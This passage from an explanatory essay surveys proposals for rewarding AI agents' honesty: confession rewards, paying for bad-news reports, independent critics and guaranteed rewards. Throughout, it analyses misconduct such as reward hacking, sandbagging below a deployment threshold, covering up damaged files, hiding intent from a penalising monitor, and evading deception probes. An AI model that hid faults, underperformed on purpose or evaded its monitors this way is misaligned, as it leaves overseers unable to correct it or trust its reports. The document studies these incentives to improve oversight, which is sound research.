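An agent could also earn a separate reward for admitting what it did. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on this idea. After the model answers, developers ask it to report what a good answer should have done, whether its answer did so, and any doubts or judgement calls. A judge model rewards the report only for honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the model's reward for its answer.

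The researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained by cheating. They don't assume that the judge is hard to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it tries the trick. Afterwards it could deny this and fool the judge half the time, or it could admit it and point to the trick in its own code, which is easy to verify. If the judge accepts the admission more than half the time, the model earns more reward on average by admitting the trick than by denying it.

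One experiment tested the argument using a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right, and the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet their accuracy kept rising, to nearly 100%.

Without such training, models admit much less. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), three models that cheated on impossible coding tasks clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of 264 cases (27%). Some of the difference may come from asking for a confession, since coding agents often answer direct questions accurately even when their reports leave things out. But Barak and colleagues asked for a confession both before and after training, on tests of behaviour the training hadn't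 covered. After training, models that had misbehaved were more likely to name the misbehaviour as a reason they had failed.

The results were worse in one test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The model had read that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to avoid exceeding the threshold. The researchers call these cases borderline. But an overseer most needs to know the motive, because an admission of wrong answers alone looks like incompetence.

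Models also confessed less reliably when they had misunderstood the task than when they had misbehaved on purpose. And they may not mention problems that nobody thought to ask about.

Subtle misconduct is a harder case for the theory. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of noticing that the assistant altered the ratings database, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding a truthful explanation and marking it wrong. The assistant gets the reward 99% of the time if it denies the change and 95% of the time if it confesses. A larger reward for admitting serious misconduct could reverse this, but it might also encourage the assistant to invent or commit serious offences.

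The two rewards also have to stay separate in practice. If the manager reads the confession before rating the server move, the agent again loses approval by admitting the damage. If the rating comes first, the manager learns about the 40 files in time to repair them but has already rewarded the cover-up. Barak and colleagues say that confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it. A model that wanted developers to keep using it would have another reason to leave serious faults out of its confession.

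Honesty in confessions may not carry over to anything else. Højmark and colleagues warn that a strongly reward-seeking model might keep its promises only because it infers that someone is grading honesty.

### How much to pay for bad news

Developers can also reward models for reporting bad news during the main task. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) reports that OpenAI is expanding its graders to do this, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026. Under the new grading, a model can earn reward for correctly pointing out that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping without doing harm. Hochberg's mathematical model shows why the size of the reward and the number of checks both matter.

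Suppose the assistant has to recover damaged files, some of which are unrecoverable. An honest attempt earns 8 points, after subtracting effort, if recovery is possible and 0 if it isn't. A convincing fake earns 6 on average, allowing for effort and the risk of discovery. Reporting that the files are unrecoverable earns 8, or 0 if the manager checks the report and finds it false. The assistant's choice depends on how likely it thinks the files are to be unrecoverable.

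| Share of reports checked | Makes an honest attempt | Fakes the files | Reports them as unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | Below 17% | Never | Above 17% |
| One in three | Below 25% | Never | Above 25% |
| One in two | Below 25% | From 25% to 50% | Above 50% |

Checking half the reports makes the assistant less honest than checking a third of them. At the higher rate, an assistant that is unsure whether the files are recoverable risks getting nothing for a sincere report, so it fakes the files instead. With too few checks, it gives up on files it could probably have recovered. To find the right rate, the manager would need to know how often fakes go unnoticed, which the manager can't observe.

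The timing of rewards for reporting also matters. When Hochberg simulated a single network learning all the tasks together, the network often failed to learn to report if these rewards began at the same time as penalties for cheating. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs. Nobody has tested these predictions on language models.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained language models on a related choice. A model examined a program and could either call it correct, which earned a reward of b without any check, or call it buggy and give an input on which it failed, which earned r only if the input exposed a bug. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, honesty about a buggy program earns more on average when pr > b. One of their models started with a p of 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

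This rule predicted the results well. No run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing about nearly all buggy programs. When pr/b was just above 1, models at first became less honest and then recovered. They became less honest because half the programs were correct, and learning to answer "correct" for those also made the models give that answer for buggy ones.

Larger rewards were not always better. When pr/b was 3, two code models' habit of reporting bugs spread to correct programs. They called about half of these buggy, although this could never earn them a reward. A manager who rewarded reports of corrupted files far too generously might likewise be told that intact files were corrupted.

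The researchers found that training a model with a generous reward first made it better at producing valid evidence, and they could then cut the reward below the level at which an untrained model would have started to bluff. In tests on logic puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the lower reward in three runs, while models that had only ever received the lower reward were at most 47% honest after 160 steps.

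### Critics on the user's side

A user who doesn't trust an agent's account could ask a second AI model to read the full record and point out faults before the user rates the work. In the model where the agent chooses to fix, disclose or hide a fault, this review raises the chance that a hidden fault is discovered. It can also change how the agent hides faults.

Suppose an assistant earns 10 for repairing damaged files or for a cover-up that goes undiscovered, and 0 for a cover-up that is discovered. A critic finds 60% of crude cover-ups but only 20% of careful ones, which take 1 extra unit of effort. After subtracting effort, the assistant gets an average of 4 from a crude cover-up and 7 from a careful one. If a repair takes 2 units of effort, the assistant gets 8 from it, so the critic has made honesty its best choice. If a repair takes 5, the careful cover-up is best unless reporting the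 damage earns more than 7.

Hochberg also concludes, more generally, that a penalty for detected cheating restores the incentive to work honestly on tasks the agent is confident it can do. On other tasks, the penalty favours concealing the cheating if concealment is less of a burden to the agent than the penalty. He cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second model monitored a reasoning model and triggered a penalty whenever it detected cheating. After long training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent.

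Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models received penalties from a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In 119 runs, the trained model got a low deception score. Yet in 75 of these, its programs passed a visible test over 10 percentage points more often than they passed the full set. When applied to the original model's activity on the same text, the probe flagged 52 of the 119 runs. Of the 67 runs it flagged in neither model, 33 still had a gap of over 10 points.

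In the same data, gaps above 30 points appeared in 72% of runs without a penalty and in 53%, 34% and 14% of runs with increasingly strong penalties. Penalties were associated with less misleading code overall, but a low deception score was still weak evidence that a particular model could be trusted.

One safeguard is an independent critic that developers never use in training. Suppose 20% of jobs contain a careful cover-up, and the training critic finds 10% of these while the independent critic finds 60%. The training critic will flag 2% of all jobs and the independent critic 12%, and the gap shows that something is wrong. If the agent has learned to evade both critics equally well, there is no gap and the method fails.

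It also matters what the critic is rewarded for. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market to judge the loan summaries. Traders who noticed the hidden signs of nationality would correctly predict a high reward and bid accordingly, without telling the overseer about the trick. A critic rewarded for predicting the user's rating would likewise have reason to leave out anything the user was likely to miss. The critic needs to be rewarded for finding faults that the user can confirm.

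The critic can also be part of the model it examines. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an honest persona stored in a small set of extra weights, which are switched off while the main model works. Training the persona therefore can't change the main model's behaviour. Confession training does change the main model's weights, so it could in theory make the model worse at its tasks.

In all of these designs, the agent can still influence the user's judgement. It produces the record that the critic reads, and it can usually speak to the user as well. It might write code that confuses the critic, or persuade the user that the critic always exaggerates. A critic does make dishonesty harder, and it helps most when the user can easily confirm the faults it finds, such as a file that won't open.

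### A guaranteed reward

A final proposal is to reduce how much the agent can gain from a better rating. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* notes that some unintended preferences would take few resources to satisfy. If a model prefers high scores, developers could give it nearly the highest score after every task, plus a small bonus for good work, unless they caught it undermining their control. This wouldn't have to spoil its training, because they could compute the rewarded update without applying it to the model in use.

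To find a large enough payment, developers would offer the model real choices, such as one between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The right payment is the one that makes the model indifferent between the two. If the model trusts the offer, it should then prefer cooperation to any scheme with less than a 99% chance of success. If it thinks there is only a 90% chance that developers will keep their word, that threshold falls to about 89%.

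Redwood Research expects that the model would have less to gain from seizing control or helping its developers' enemies, and less reason to hide what it wants. It also thinks the model's better motives might have more influence, especially in work that people can't check. The essay compares a reward-seeking model to a hungry dog, which obeys a trainer who is watching but is less reliable when the trainer can't see it or when there is other food around.

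In the server move, suppose the assistant is guaranteed 9.5 units and gets another 0.5 if the work looks clean. Hidden damage is discovered 10% of the time. If discovery forfeits everything, including the guaranteed units, hiding the damage earns 9 on average and reporting it earns 9.5, so the assistant reports it. But Redwood Research would withdraw the guaranteed reward only for dangerous behaviour. If hiding damage to a few files doesn't count as dangerous, a discovered cover-up loses only the bonus. Hiding then earns 9.95 on average, so the assistant still hides the damage, though it gains only 0.45 units by doing so.

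It also weakens the incentive to do good work. With only 0.5 units at stake, the assistant would repair the files only if doing so took less than 0.5 units of effort. This sharpens the trade-off between disclosure and repair. Redwood Research acknowledges that a satisfied model might stop trying after its code had failed a few tests. Further training might restore its effort, but could also lead it to pursue more than the guaranteed payment.

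Models with mixed motives pose a more serious risk. If 90% of a model's motivation is an easily satisfied desire for reward and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first leaves the desire for power to drive its behaviour, although the model would still have a lot to lose if developers caught it. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to search thoroughly for ambitious goals before they try this. Current tests are worst at determining whether the remaining motives are good.

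The evidence so far is two chats with Claude Opus 4.6. The model could choose between a $50 donation to charity with a $5 bonus and a 90% chance of something else it wanted. It said it had no hidden wants of this kind. In one chat it reluctantly picked the donation, and in the other it declined both options. Its denial may be true, or the model may have thought that admitting to such wants would look bad.

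### The proposals compared

Agreement is the hardest of the four problems for these methods to solve. A user who likes being agreed with will approve of agreement at every step, may never see a bad outcome, and can ignore a critic. Penalising agreement addresses the problem more directly.

| Proposal | Concealment | Agreement | Manipulation | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Removes the gain from multi-step schemes, but not from a misleading report | No direct effect | Removes the gain from slow groundwork, but not from a persuasive reply | Removes the gain from preparing to alter later ratings |
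| Approval after the outcome | Removes the gain if the fault surfaces before the rating | Helps if the mistake has visible results | Helps if users learn what they missed and their wishes haven't changed | Gives the agent a reason to fake the outcome |
| Separate reward for confessing | Brings faults to light afterwards | Helps if the report asks about it | Helps if the agent recognises it as a fault | Helps if the judge can follow the admission |
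| Critics | Makes discovery more likely, but can favour subtler hiding | Exposes the mistake, which the user may still prefer | Can warn the user, who may not listen | Helps if the critic sees records that the agent can't alter |
| Guaranteed reward | Reduces the gain, but deters only if hiding forfeits the reward | Reduces the gain slightly | Reduces the gain, with the same condition | Reduces the gain for models that want only cheap rewards |
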